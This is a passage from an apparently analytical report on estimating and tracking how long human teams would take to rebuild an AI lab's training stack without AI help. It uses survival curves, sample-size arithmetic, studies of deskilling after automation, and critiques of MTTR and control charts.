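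For the six teams, it falls in equal steps:

| Days | Estimated chance of still working |
|---|---|
| 0 to 18 | 100% |
| 18 to 24 | 83% |
| 24 to 30 | 67% |
| 30 to 45 | 50% |
| 45 to 80 | 33% |
| 80 to 90 | 17% |

The restricted mean is the area under this curve up to a chosen limit. With a limit of 90 days, it is 18 + 5 + 4 + 7.5 + 11.7 + 1.7 = 47.8 days, the same as averaging the six times with the sixth counted as 90. On average, the company would spend that many of the first 90 days after a failure without a complete stack.

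As with the area score, the result depends on the limit. With a 60-day limit, the same six teams have a restricted mean of 39.5 days. The measure also becomes less useful when most teams don't finish. With a 30-day limit, the two labs in the earlier example have restricted means of 26.6 and 29.4 days, both close to 30 because most of their teams count as 30. The share of teams that finish is then much more informative.

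So far, the Kaplan–Meier curve has only shown how many teams were still working. It becomes more useful when teams stop at different times without finishing. Suppose the sixth team stopped on day 40 because the lab needed its engineers for a real outage. Only two teams would still be working just before day 45, so when one of them finished, the curve would fall from 50% to 25%. The restricted mean would be 43.3 days. Dropping the interrupted team would give 39.4, and treating it as finished on day 40 would give 39.5.

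This calculation assumes that the interrupted team had the same prospects as the two that carried on, both of which finished. That is reasonable if the lab called the team away for an unrelated reason, but not if the team gave up because it was stuck. The lab should normally count a stuck team as unfinished on day 90, which brings the restricted mean back to 47.8. It should also avoid METR's pay incentives, which gave the people with the worst prospects the most reason to leave.

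Lefler (2026), in *When the Clock Starts Ticking*, applied the Kaplan–Meier curve to recovery time objectives using 800 simulated incidents. The security incidents had an RTO of 24 hours. The resolved ones had a median recovery time of 23.2 hours, just within the target. Including the 21 unresolved incidents raised the estimated median to 26.0 hours, just outside it. The formula behind the simulation has a median of about 20 hours, so neither estimate was very accurate. Unresolved incidents made up less than 7% of the total, a smaller share than one unfinished team out of six (17%).

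### Separating the team from the task

When several teams have each rebuilt several components, the lab can use a model to separate the reasons for a slow result:

log(time) = component + team + familiarity + error

The component term is the logarithm of the time a typical team would need to rebuild that part of the stack. The team term is how much faster or slower this team is than a typical team overall. The familiarity term depends on how well the team knew the component before the drill, for example whether its members had written the code, reviewed it or never seen it. The error term covers everything else, such as a lucky training run or an engineer catching flu.

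Because the model adds logarithms, each factor multiplies the time. Suppose a typical team needs 10 days to rebuild the data pipeline. Another team usually takes 1.5 times as long as a typical team, has never seen this pipeline, which doubles the time, and has some luck, which cuts the time by a fifth. That team will take 10 × 1.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 24 days.

Without the familiarity term, the lab could mistake a good team working on unfamiliar code for a slow team. But multiplying all rebuild times by the same familiarity factor is probably wrong too, because METR's contractors seemed to need a fairly fixed amount of extra time rather than a fixed multiple. The lab could let the effect of familiarity differ between components, or leave relearning out of the model and add it as a separate number of days.

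One drill can't separate the team term from the error term. If a team takes twice as long as expected, it may be slow or just unlucky. If the same team is slow on all four components it rebuilds, bad luck is a much less likely explanation.

Jørgensen fitted a similar model that left out familiarity to the 494 developers who had each completed the same ten tasks. Lasting differences between developers accounted for 63% of the variation that remained after allowing for the tasks, and variation in the same person's performance accounted for the other 37%. In a group of 20 developers, the split was 64% and 36%.

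If rebuild teams behave similarly, a lab should expect an unusually good or bad result to be less extreme the next time. A team that takes half the typical time on one component should take about 65% of the typical time on the next (0.5^0.63 = 0.65). The team in the example that took 18 days, compared with the typical 43, would probably need about 25 days on another stack of the same difficulty.

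Repeated drills also help find weaknesses that an average hides. Each drill covers a different component so that it doesn't just test memory. Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues warn in *Mastering Variation in Human Studies* that combining results across tasks or participants can overrate or underrate performance on a single task. Team B in the earlier example was quick at everything except post-training, but its team term alone wouldn't reveal this.

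### What six teams can show

The uncertainty in a typical time depends on how much teams differ and how many take part. On the logarithmic scale, with σ = 0.7 and six teams, the standard error is

0.7 / √6 = 0.286

For a 95% range, the lab multiplies this by 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96, because it has to estimate σ from the same six teams. The result is 0.735, and e^0.735 = 2.1, so the typical time could be about twice the estimate or half of it. For an estimate of 43 days, the range is about 20 to 90 days.

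Even this is slightly optimistic, because it treats all six times as fully known. A simpler check doesn't assume a lognormal distribution. The true median lies between the fastest and slowest of six randomly chosen teams unless all six are on the same side of it, which has a 2 in 64 chance, or about 3%. In the example, the lab can be 97% confident that the median is longer than 18 days and shorter than the sixth team's time, which is unknown but above 90 days.

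Adding drills helps, but it matters who does them. If lasting differences between teams make up 63% of the variation, as they did for Jørgensen's developers, the lab gets the following ranges:

| Design | Total drills | Typical time known to within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 6 teams, one drill each | 6 | 2.1 |
| 6 teams, three drills each | 18 | 1.9 |
| 18 teams, one drill each | 18 | 1.4 |

To learn about a typical team, the lab should recruit new teams. Repeating drills with the same team is worthwhile mainly when the lab wants to know about that particular team, for example because it would call that team first in an emergency.

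A precise estimate would take a lot of work. The lab would need about 14 teams to know the typical time within a factor of 1.5, and about 40 to know it within a factor of 1.25. The six example teams, with four people each, use 1,148 person-days, about five years of one engineer's work. Forty teams at the same average would use about 35 years. Few companies could spare those engineers, and many wouldn't have 40 different teams capable of attempting the work.

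METR has had similar trouble with tasks much shorter than a rebuild lasting several weeks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and no usable human times for 29% of its tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed timed attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and the other 26 used estimates. Measured human times are therefore scarcest for the longest tasks.

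Asking experts to estimate the rebuild time would save money but add uncertainty. Where METR had both an estimate and measured times, the estimates had a σ of 1.05, so about 80% were within a factor of four of the measured time. These estimates were for tasks of a few hours or days that someone had completed. An estimate for an entire stack that nobody has rebuilt without AI would probably be less accurate.

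### Typical team, best team or available team

There is a good argument for reporting the best team's time, since in a real disaster the company would presumably call its strongest engineers first. A single success also proves that people can still rebuild the system without AI help, which matters a lot if that is in doubt.

A lab can improve its best time just by testing more teams. If a typical team needs 43 days and σ is 0.7, the fastest of six teams will usually take about 18 days and the fastest of 20 about 12, even though the engineers are no better. The best time also partly reflects luck, and the people who achieved it may have left by the time the lab needs them.

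The median doesn't have these problems. A larger sample makes it more precise without pushing it up or down, so it is the better number for comparing two labs. But half of the teams take longer than the median, some much longer, and a company in trouble might have to rely on a slower team.

The chance that an available team meets the target is closest to what a company setting an RTO needs to know. To measure it, the lab could pick a date at random and draw a team from the engineers who were working and reachable that day. Some of the best people would be on holiday, as they might be in a real failure. If the lab instead lets managers choose the teams, the results will be closer to what its best team can do.

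The chance of meeting a target is also hard to measure precisely. If the target is 60 days, four of the six teams (67%) met it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%. Even if all six had met it, the lab could be 95% confident only that the chance was above 61%. It would need 29 successes out of 29 to be equally confident that the chance was above 90%.

A company could improve its chance of success by starting several teams at once. If each team had a 67% chance and their results were independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeded would be 96%. But the results probably wouldn't be independent, because three teams from the same lab might all lack the same knowledge of post-training, and they would compete for the same chips. The true chance might be only a little higher than for one team.

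The lab should lead with the chance that an available team would meet the target, stated as a count, such as "4 of 6 teams finished within 60 days", because "67%" would hide how small the sample is. It should also publish the median and list every team's time, including the unfinished one, so that readers can apply a different target. The lab should include the best time in that list but not in the headline.

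## Does working with automation make people slower without it?

A team that meets its recovery time target this year could miss the same target three years later, even if the stack is no bigger. Engineers might lose skills they no longer practise, or AI might write more of the code without anyone learning how it works. There is some evidence for both, but most studies measure how well people work without AI, and very few measure how long they take. The tasks in these studies are also far smaller than rebuilding a training codebase.

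People have long worried that automation makes them less able to work without it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the worry to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less ready its operator is to take over when it fails. AI researchers have mostly left the subject to other fields. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none about deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use. A keyword search can miss papers that use other words, but there is clearly little evidence.

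### Code that nobody learned

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and the library was Trio, which helps a program handle several jobs at once. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. Engineer's Codex reports that 26 people had an AI assistant for the tasks and 26 did not. The median time was about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 minutes without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

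The quiz results differed much more. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial. That gap of 17 percentage points means the AI group scored about a quarter lower, although news reports call it "17% lower". The gap was widest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to repair a system alone.

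The trial measured understanding, not how quickly people could work after losing their AI. None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill with it to lose. The results therefore apply more to engineers who join a lab after agents have taken over the coding than to those who wrote the original system by hand.

How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Participants who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

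In a second experiment, reported in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Afterwards, both groups answered questions about their own code and then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot.

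Students who had used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on the questions. When they lost the agent, they were no faster than the other group and only slightly more accurate, despite starting with better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent group did worse than the other group. The adjustment is debatable, because the better code was one of the benefits of using the agent.

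This is one of the few experiments to time people after they lose an agent, and it didn't find a large slowdown. A lab could be in a similar position, with an excellent codebase that its engineers don't understand very well. The code would help them rebuild if it survived, but if they lost the files too, they would have only their understanding to work from.

*Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) offers an explanation for why poor understanding can add so much time. It argues that writing code line by line gives programmers a hunch about where a fault might be, which they don't get from accepting AI-written code. It cites an earlier experiment in which people using the AI tool Copilot finished about a minute sooner on average, but an average of finishing times would leave out the three Copilot users who never finished because debugging took too long.

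### Fewer comments on each line

Engineers have traditionally learned about each other's code by reviewing it. Bodkin and colleagues looked for changes in this habit at 224 organisations that publish AI software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI-written contributions, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

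By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for those without. These figures exclude accounts that automatically submitted huge numbers of changes, whose changes received even less attention.

The rate could have fallen because people paid less attention to the code, or because they spread the same attention over more code. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, or 2.83 times as much as before. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as many lines, the rate would fall to 35% of its old value. This is close to the observed 36%, but partly by luck, because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of contributions. Still, reviewers may be commenting as much as ever while understanding a smaller share of the code.

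Comments are also a poor record of what people know. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add, or discuss it in a meeting instead. Automated tools may catch the small mistakes that people used to point out. The share of ordinary pull requests that received at least one human review stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use. Bodkin and colleagues warn that neither a stable nor a changing metric proves anything about comprehension. Their data come from public projects, which may differ from the private code at a large lab.

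The 64% fall in the comment rate is a reason to run a drill on the code that received the least review. It doesn't mean that relearning will take 64% longer, and a lab can't use any of these findings to calculate how many extra days it would need.

### Experts who stop practising

Older engineers who once did everything by hand present a different problem, and the best-known evidence on experts comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. It compared how often they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen.

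| Period | AI on during the examination | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

During the study, the AI tool switched on or off automatically by date, on a random schedule. The doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without it, and the 22.4% comes from the days when it was off. Later papers sometimes get this design wrong. *The enrichment paradox*, for example, describes doctors who used AI for 12 weeks and then had it removed, but the clinics never withdrew the tool during the study.

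The random schedule makes it fair to compare the last two rows, but the main result compares the first two, and patients were not randomly assigned to come before or after the tool arrived. Other things also changed. Poland suspended a national screening programme, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been rushed. The study can't rule out rushing because it has no data on how long they spent looking as they withdrew the endoscope.

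The third row is also odd, because doctors using the AI still found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. After adjustment for differences between patients, though, this gap could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues think that exposure to AI weakened the doctors' own performance and that the tool made up for only part of the loss. Alternatively, something else may have lowered detection in every examination during the second period. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, interprets that study's results as a "reassuring signal" that doctors learn over time when they use such tools.

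Even if AI caused the whole decline, doctors with decades of experience probably didn't forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people become less motivated and less focused when they expect help. Focus might return within days once the help is gone, so losing it would add less time to a six-week rebuild than losing knowledge would.

The study measured quality, but in a rebuild drill lower-quality work takes longer, because the clock runs until the system passes. Suppose a rebuilt system has 20 faults and each round of checking finds half of those that remain. After five rounds, less than one fault is left on average. If engineers become a fifth worse at finding faults, so that each round finds 40%, they will need six rounds to reach the same point.

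Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) did ask experts to work without their AI and looked at how long they took. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, they spent a year with 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had adopted an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. Seven were dosimetrists, who work out how to aim radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue. Planning was 15% faster with the tool. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

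The researchers then asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch during a workshop. They managed it, but it took longer than it used to. That is nearly the question a rebuild drill asks, and the answer is the one a pessimist would expect. Unfortunately, the paper gives no times, no earlier measurements of the same people and no comparison group. The plan may have been harder than usual, or the workshop may have been a distracting place to work. (One remark about having "unlearned" some techniques comes from a participant whom the paper lists as a physicist, so it isn't even certain who did the exercise.)

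Self-reports from programmers are more mixed. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked developers to compare programming with and without AI. They said that with AI they used the debugger less, read less documentation, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported practically no difference in finding and fixing bugs or solving hard problems independently. People can overestimate or underestimate their own skills, so a lab shouldn't use a survey in place of a drill.

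### When the tool disappears

An accounting case comes closer to a real outage. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a company whose managers chose to discontinue its software for fixed-asset accounting, which covers things a business keeps for years, such as buildings and machines. The software seemed to work well, and the company discovered how much its employees had come to depend on it only after they stopped using it.

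According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, which interviewed Rinta-Kahila, the accountants could not complete the task without the software, which caused major problems for clients. In a drill, the lab would have had to record this result as unfinished. The 2018 paper also examines how the employees and the company recovered, so the loss wasn't necessarily permanent.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, describe how such a loss can build up. As people rely more on automation, they become complacent. They pay less attention to the process, make less effort to maintain their skills, and check the output less carefully. Managers become complacent too, and neither group may notice the decline. The study shows that normal performance can look fine until the tool is removed, but it covers one organisation and has no comparison group, so it can't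 be used to estimate how common the problem is or how many days it adds.

Outages of AI coding tools could provide better evidence, because they remove help from many people at once, whether or not those people would have volunteered for a study. The nearest example is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky that used the ban as a natural experiment with 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers were slightly slower on routine tasks.

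This result doesn't support the claim that losing AI slows everyone down. But the ban came only months after ChatGPT's release, so people had little time to lose skills, and the chatbot of early 2023 could not manage a codebase the way agents do now. Some programmers may also have found a way around the ban. A similar study of a long agent outage in 2026 could produce a very different result, especially if it compared repair times for human-written and agent-written code.

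### A model of fading skill

Since there are so few measurements, some researchers have turned to mathematics. *The enrichment paradox* models how a person's capability changes when AI does some of the work:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. The first term is learning, which happens only on the share of work that people still do, 1 − D. Learning is easier when people already know more, but it slows as they approach full capability. The small number ε lets people learn something even when H is zero. The second term is forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

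If people delegate everything, D = 1 and the learning term vanishes. Capability then shrinks by the same proportion in each period:

H = H₀e^(−βt)

The paper uses β = 0.02 per week for doctors because this gives a 21% loss after 12 weeks, the same as the relative fall in the colonoscopy study. That calculation assumes the doctors used AI continuously, but the AI was on for only 53% of examinations after its introduction, so D was closer to 0.53. If we ignore any learning on the other days, β would have to be about 0.037, nearly twice as large. A curve with one adjustable number can always be fitted to one data point, so the match is not evidence that the equation is right.

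In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. Together, the equations can produce a sudden collapse in capability. In simulations, capability stays above 0.80 while AI scores below 0.80 on the paper's scale, then falls to about 0.16 when AI reaches 0.90. The name refers to an ecological model in which giving prey more food can destabilise the system.

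Now suppose the AI disappears, so that D = 0 and people do all the work. The forgetting term vanishes and the time to climb from capability H₀ to H₁ is

t = [1 / (α(1 + ε))] × ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((H₀ + ε)(1 − H₁))]

With the paper's α of 0.05 and a climb in H from 0.01 to 0.5, this formula gives recovery times of 27.9 units when ε is 0.25 and 77.7 when ε is 0.01, close to the simulated 28.0 and 77.8. Recovery takes longer with a small ε because people who know almost nothing have little to build on. At H = 0.01, H + ε is 0.26 with the larger ε and 0.02 with the smaller, so learning starts at one-thirteenth the speed with the smaller ε. The total time is only 2.8 times as long because learning speeds up as capability returns.

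The result depends heavily on where people start:

| Capability when AI disappears | Time to reach 0.5 if ε = 0.25 | Time to reach 0.5 if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28 units | 78 units |
| 0.10 | 22 units | 42 units |
| 0.30 | 10 units | 17 units |

A workforce that keeps some of its skill recovers several times faster than one that has lost nearly all of it. In the model, regular practice helps people keep that skill. When AI scores 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without it roughly doubles their long-run capability, from 0.159 to 0.305.

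The paper sometimes makes recovery sound much harder than it is under its own equation. It says that people starting from zero would need about 2,000 time units to reach a capability of 0.5 with AI removed, and calls this practically infeasible, but the equation gives 92. The 2,000 equals 1/(αε), which is how long people would take to reach full capability if they kept learning at their starting speed. In the equation, learning speeds up because each bit makes the next easier. People can still get stuck near zero in the model, but only if they keep delegating.

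All of these numbers come from a model, not from measurements of anyone's recovery, and nobody has measured ε for an engineering team. The paper also fits its equation to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, with internet adoption standing in for technology use, but it acknowledges that this can't show what caused the scores to fall. It calls the threshold for collapse a hypothesis. The most useful idea for a lab is that rebuild times might stay fairly steady for years and then rise quickly, so a few good results would provide little reassurance.

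### Relearning and production breaks

Experienced engineers would probably relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later timed himself relearning them. After a month, relearning a list took about a fifth less time than learning it had. He tested only himself, and the syllables had no meaning, but his method suits a rebuild drill because it measures memory by the time people save when they relearn.

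*The enrichment paradox* uses ε to allow for this. A value of 0.25 represents people who keep traces of what they learned, and 0.01 represents an institution that has lost the knowledge. The difference between 28 and 78 units therefore partly reflects whether a lab still has its experienced staff. Apart from ε, the equation treats a lapsed expert and a beginner with the same H as identical, which is probably too pessimistic about the expert.

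Some skills also last longer than others. The paper cites a 1998 review of skill-decay studies by Arthur and colleagues as consistent with well-practised physical procedures fading slowly and loosely held facts fading quickly. An engineer who hasn't written code by hand for a year may still know how to debug a program but forget which settings keep a training run stable. In a drill, the lab might see engineers take longer to relearn such details before it saw them build more slowly.

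Manufacturers face a similar problem when they stop making a product and start again. Workers usually get faster with each unit they build, and cost estimators assume they lose some of that experience during a long break. When Lockheed cut production of its TriStar airliner in the 1970s, the labour needed for each aircraft rose again.

By a common rule of thumb in manufacturing, each doubling of experience cuts the time per unit by 20%. Suppose a team's first rebuild takes 40 days and it follows this rule through a series of similar stacks. The eighth rebuild takes 20.5 days and the ninth would take 19.7. If the team loses half of its experience during a long break before the ninth, that rebuild takes as long as the fifth should have, 23.8 days, which is only 21% longer. If the team has forgotten everything, or everyone has left, the rebuild takes 40 days again.

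This is encouraging for labs whose engineers once did the work themselves, but much less so where an agent wrote the code and nobody read it, because people would be learning that code for the first time. Such code will probably make up more of the rebuild as experienced engineers leave and agents rewrite more of the stack. I therefore expect relearning times to grow, but no study gives a credible estimate of how fast.

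### Better written records

AI could also shorten rebuilds by giving people a reason to write things down. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they couldn't before. Some said they had written down standards and background knowledge that had existed only in their heads, because an agent needs them to do the work properly. For example, an agent may need a document to find out why the data pipeline skips certain files, whereas a colleague could ask.

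Those notes would help people too, if the notes survived the failure. *The enrichment paradox* treats documentation and training programmes as ways to raise ε, and recommends keeping ε above about 0.10. Under the recovery formula, climbing from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 78 time units when ε is 0.01 and 43 when ε is 0.10. Nobody knows whether notes could raise ε that much, or how many pages it would take.

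Notes written for an agent may not suit a person under pressure. They might list rules without reasons, or leave out steps that the agent can work out. They can also go out of date, and an engineer who follows an old instruction may lose more time than one who has none. The survey collected developers' answers about their work and didn't time any repairs, so it can't show whether the notes help. A lab could test this by giving two similar teams the same files to rebuild from, and giving only one team the notes.

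## How can a lab tell whether human rebuild times are getting longer?

A lab can't learn from studies how fast its engineers' rebuild times will grow, so it has to time its own people year after year. Many companies already plot their MTTR over time to see whether repairs are getting slower, but this works badly even for ordinary outages, which are far more common than rebuild drills.

### Why MTTR trends mislead

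In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Davidovič, a Google engineer, tested whether a known improvement would show up in MTTR. He took real incident records from several companies, randomly split each company's incidents into two groups, shortened the incidents in one group, and compared the two MTTRs. He repeated this many times with new splits.

Courtney Nash, who started the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public reports on software failures, ran the same experiment on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) reports that the shortened incidents had the longer MTTR about a third of the time. *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* says that Nash shortened them by 10%, and that only a company with thousands of incidents came close to detecting the change reliably, though few companies have that many. Three of Davidovič's data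 sets contained 350, 798 and 2,186 incidents, according to Nash's slides for *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022).

A few very long incidents can distort MTTR. *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (Bunschoten, 2025) compared Google outages that began soon after their cause appeared with outages whose cause had been present for much longer. The MTTRs were similar, at 27.8 and 24.5 hours. Without the longest outage in each group, they were 25.1 and 11.7 hours. One 1,063-hour outage accounted for more than half of the second group's average.

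Leaving out the longest outages makes the average steadier, but those are the outages that customers notice most. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, gives an example in which half of all outages last under 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts over 10 hours. The mean is just over an hour. But a customer is more likely to run into a long outage than a short one, and Brooker puts the average that customers experience at around 6 hours. (That is the full length of the outage a customer runs into. By Brooker's own formula, the wait still ahead of them averages about 3 hours.)

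Random variation can also look like a trend. In *MTTR*, a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, Lorin Hochstein simulated 25 repair times for each month from the same distribution, with a true mean of 15 minutes. The monthly MTTR was below 5 minutes in the first two months and about 12 minutes in the third. It then fell steadily until month 8, stayed at 5 minutes or less until month 11, and jumped in month 12. A manager who saw these figures might praise the team for its summer results and investigate the December increase, although the underlying distribution had not changed.

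Hochstein chose an extreme distribution in which about 62% of repairs take one minute. Its variance is infinite, so averaging more incidents improves the estimate very slowly. He believes real incidents are distributed like this but says he hasn't shown it.

The case against MTTR is strongest for small changes. If repair times followed the distribution in Brooker's example, a company comparing the average logarithm of repair times between two periods would need about 2,300 incidents per period for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% cut. It would need only 54 per period to detect a doubling. Many companies have that many incidents in a year, so random noise alone doesn't hide large changes.

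The mix of incidents also changes, which is a bigger problem. Nash mentions that the video company Wistia once had a 116-hour incident that turned out to be an update to some logs. If a company has an incident like that this year and none next year, its MTTR will fall even if nobody gets better at repairs. Collecting more incidents doesn't fix this if AI keeps taking over the easy ones and leaves people with a harder mix.

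MTTR remains popular anyway. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), a podcast recorded at a conference for reliability engineers, Alexander complains that MTTR came up again in a keynote speech. Byrum says that it has come back even though Davidovič discredited it.

### Cloudflare's control chart

Control charts are a standard tool in factories for telling a real change from ordinary variation. A chart plots results in order, with limits usually set three standard deviations above and below the mean. Engineers investigate only the results outside the limits. If results keep falling outside, the process is not "under statistical control", and its past average is a poor predictor of future results.

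In Surfing Complexity's *TTR* (2024), Hochstein predicted that repair times for software incidents would fail this test. A year later, in Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control*, he tried it on incidents from the public status page of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic. He removed maintenance work and anything related to billing, including the four longest incidents, which lasted 22 to 223 days. He also left out incidents with only one update because he couldn't calculate their length automatically.

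That left 591 incidents from 2025, several of which lasted far longer than the upper limit. The longest lasted about 18 days, and Cloudflare had classed it as minor. The longest critical incident, a global outage on 18 November, lasted 7 hours and 40 minutes. Hochstein concluded that incident response will never be under statistical control and that MTTR "will forever be useless".

Points outside the chart's limits can't show whether Cloudflare's response changed during the year, because they may only reflect a long tail in its repair times. For normally distributed results, only about 0.3% of points from a stable process fall outside three-sigma limits. But Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, note that up to about 11% can fall outside them for other distributions. With the distribution in Brooker's example, about 1.5% of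 repairs from a stable process would be above the upper limit, or 9 out of 591. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise setting limits from the percentiles of the data when the data are clearly skewed.

Hochstein's explanation also mixes two meanings of control. He argues that a system is by definition out of control during an incident, so the time people take to end the incident can't be under statistical control. But a fire brigade's response times can be steady from year to year, even though a burning house is out of control. His better reason is that incidents differ enormously. Whether a repair takes 20 minutes or four hours may depend on whether someone who knows the relevant detail is available.

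If differences between incidents cause most of the trouble, plotting each kind of incident separately should help. The blog Entropic Thoughts gives the example of software that occasionally pauses to clear its memory. Its response times look out of control when plotted together, but the responses with a pause and those without would each be in control if plotted separately.

### What a planned drill changes

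A long time in a drill is much easier to interpret than a long repair time in a real incident, because a drill gives every team the same problem. Hochstein quotes John Allspaw, a specialist in software incidents, as saying that a long repair time could mean either a complex incident handled well or a simple one handled poorly.

Drill times should also vary less than outage times. On a logarithmic scale, the outages in Brooker's example have a standard deviation (σ) of about 1.3, compared with the 0.7 assumed earlier for rebuild teams. But a lab might manage only six rebuilds a year, while Cloudflare had 591 usable incidents.

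Six results a year are too few for an ordinary control chart. With a typical time of 43 days and σ = 0.7, the upper three-sigma limit for a single team is 43 × e^2.1, or 351 days, and the lab would have stopped the drill long before then. For the geometric mean of six teams, the limit is 101 days, so rebuild times would have to rise to about 2.4 times their old level before a typical round exceeded it.

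Cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts detect small and moderate shifts sooner than the ordinary chart. They add up how far recent results exceed the expected value, so several slightly slow rounds can together raise an alarm. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend using both charts, but say that reliable limits generally require "impractically large" samples from before monitoring starts. A lab with one round of six drills has far too little data and would do better to plan a specific comparison between years.

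### Other reasons a rebuild might take longer

If the median rebuild time doubles between two rounds, engineers may have lost skill or understanding. Several other changes could also lengthen the time, and some could hide a real decline in either.

| Change between rounds | Effect on the measured time | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The system grows | Longer, even if people are just as capable | Also rebuild an older system that never changes |
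| Experienced staff leave | Longer, even if nobody who stays gets slower | Record how well each person knows the system |
| Teams have done earlier drills | Shorter, because they remember the answers | Include new teams in every round |
| Documentation improves | Shorter, even if people know less | Keep the older system's documents as they were |
| Different people take part | Longer or shorter | Choose people at random and record refusals |

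Growth is probably the largest of these for an AI stack. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers 33,228 proposed changes to vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving AI models. Developers may not have accepted all of them, and some remove code. Still, a team that rebuilt either program twice, two years apart, would hardly be doing the same task.

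Staff turnover can quickly change the average rebuild time. Suppose experienced teams take 20 days, new teams take 40, and new teams rise from 20% to 60% of the total. The mean rises from 24 days to 32, although neither kind of team has slowed down. A company checking whether it can meet its recovery target should use the 32-day mean, because engineers who have left can't help. To find out whether using AI has weakened its engineers' skills, it should compare people with similar experience.

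### Adding an anchor system

The lab can separate some of these causes by rebuilding both the current system and an older one, called the anchor, in every round. The lab has frozen the anchor, along with its documents, acceptance test and chips, so if teams take longer to rebuild it, changes to the system can't be the reason.

| | First round | Later round | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor system | 20 days | 25 days | 1.25 |
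| Current system | 30 days | 60 days | 2.00 |

The anchor takes 1.25 times as long as before, and the lab attributes this to the people. The rest of the rise comes from the system:

2.00 / 1.25 = 1.6

So the doubling splits into a factor of 1.25 from the people and 1.6 from the system. If the people hadn't changed, the current system would have taken 60 / 1.25 = 48 days to rebuild.

The current system may be harder to rebuild because it contains more code, or because AI wrote the code and nobody learned it. For example, the 1.6 could come from a system with 28% more to rebuild, in which each part took 25% longer because people didn't understand it (1.28 × 1.25). The second cause is the kind of dependence on AI that the drills exist to detect, so it would be a mistake to treat the 1.6 as harmless growth.

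To separate the two, the lab could ask outside engineers who have never seen either version to rebuild the first round's system and the current one. If the current version takes them 1.28 times as long, that is a reasonable estimate of how much the task has grown. The remaining factor of 1.25 would suggest that the lab's own engineers had lost some of their advantage. The estimate would be imperfect because outsiders may find AI-written code easier or harder to learn than other code.

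### Testing the split

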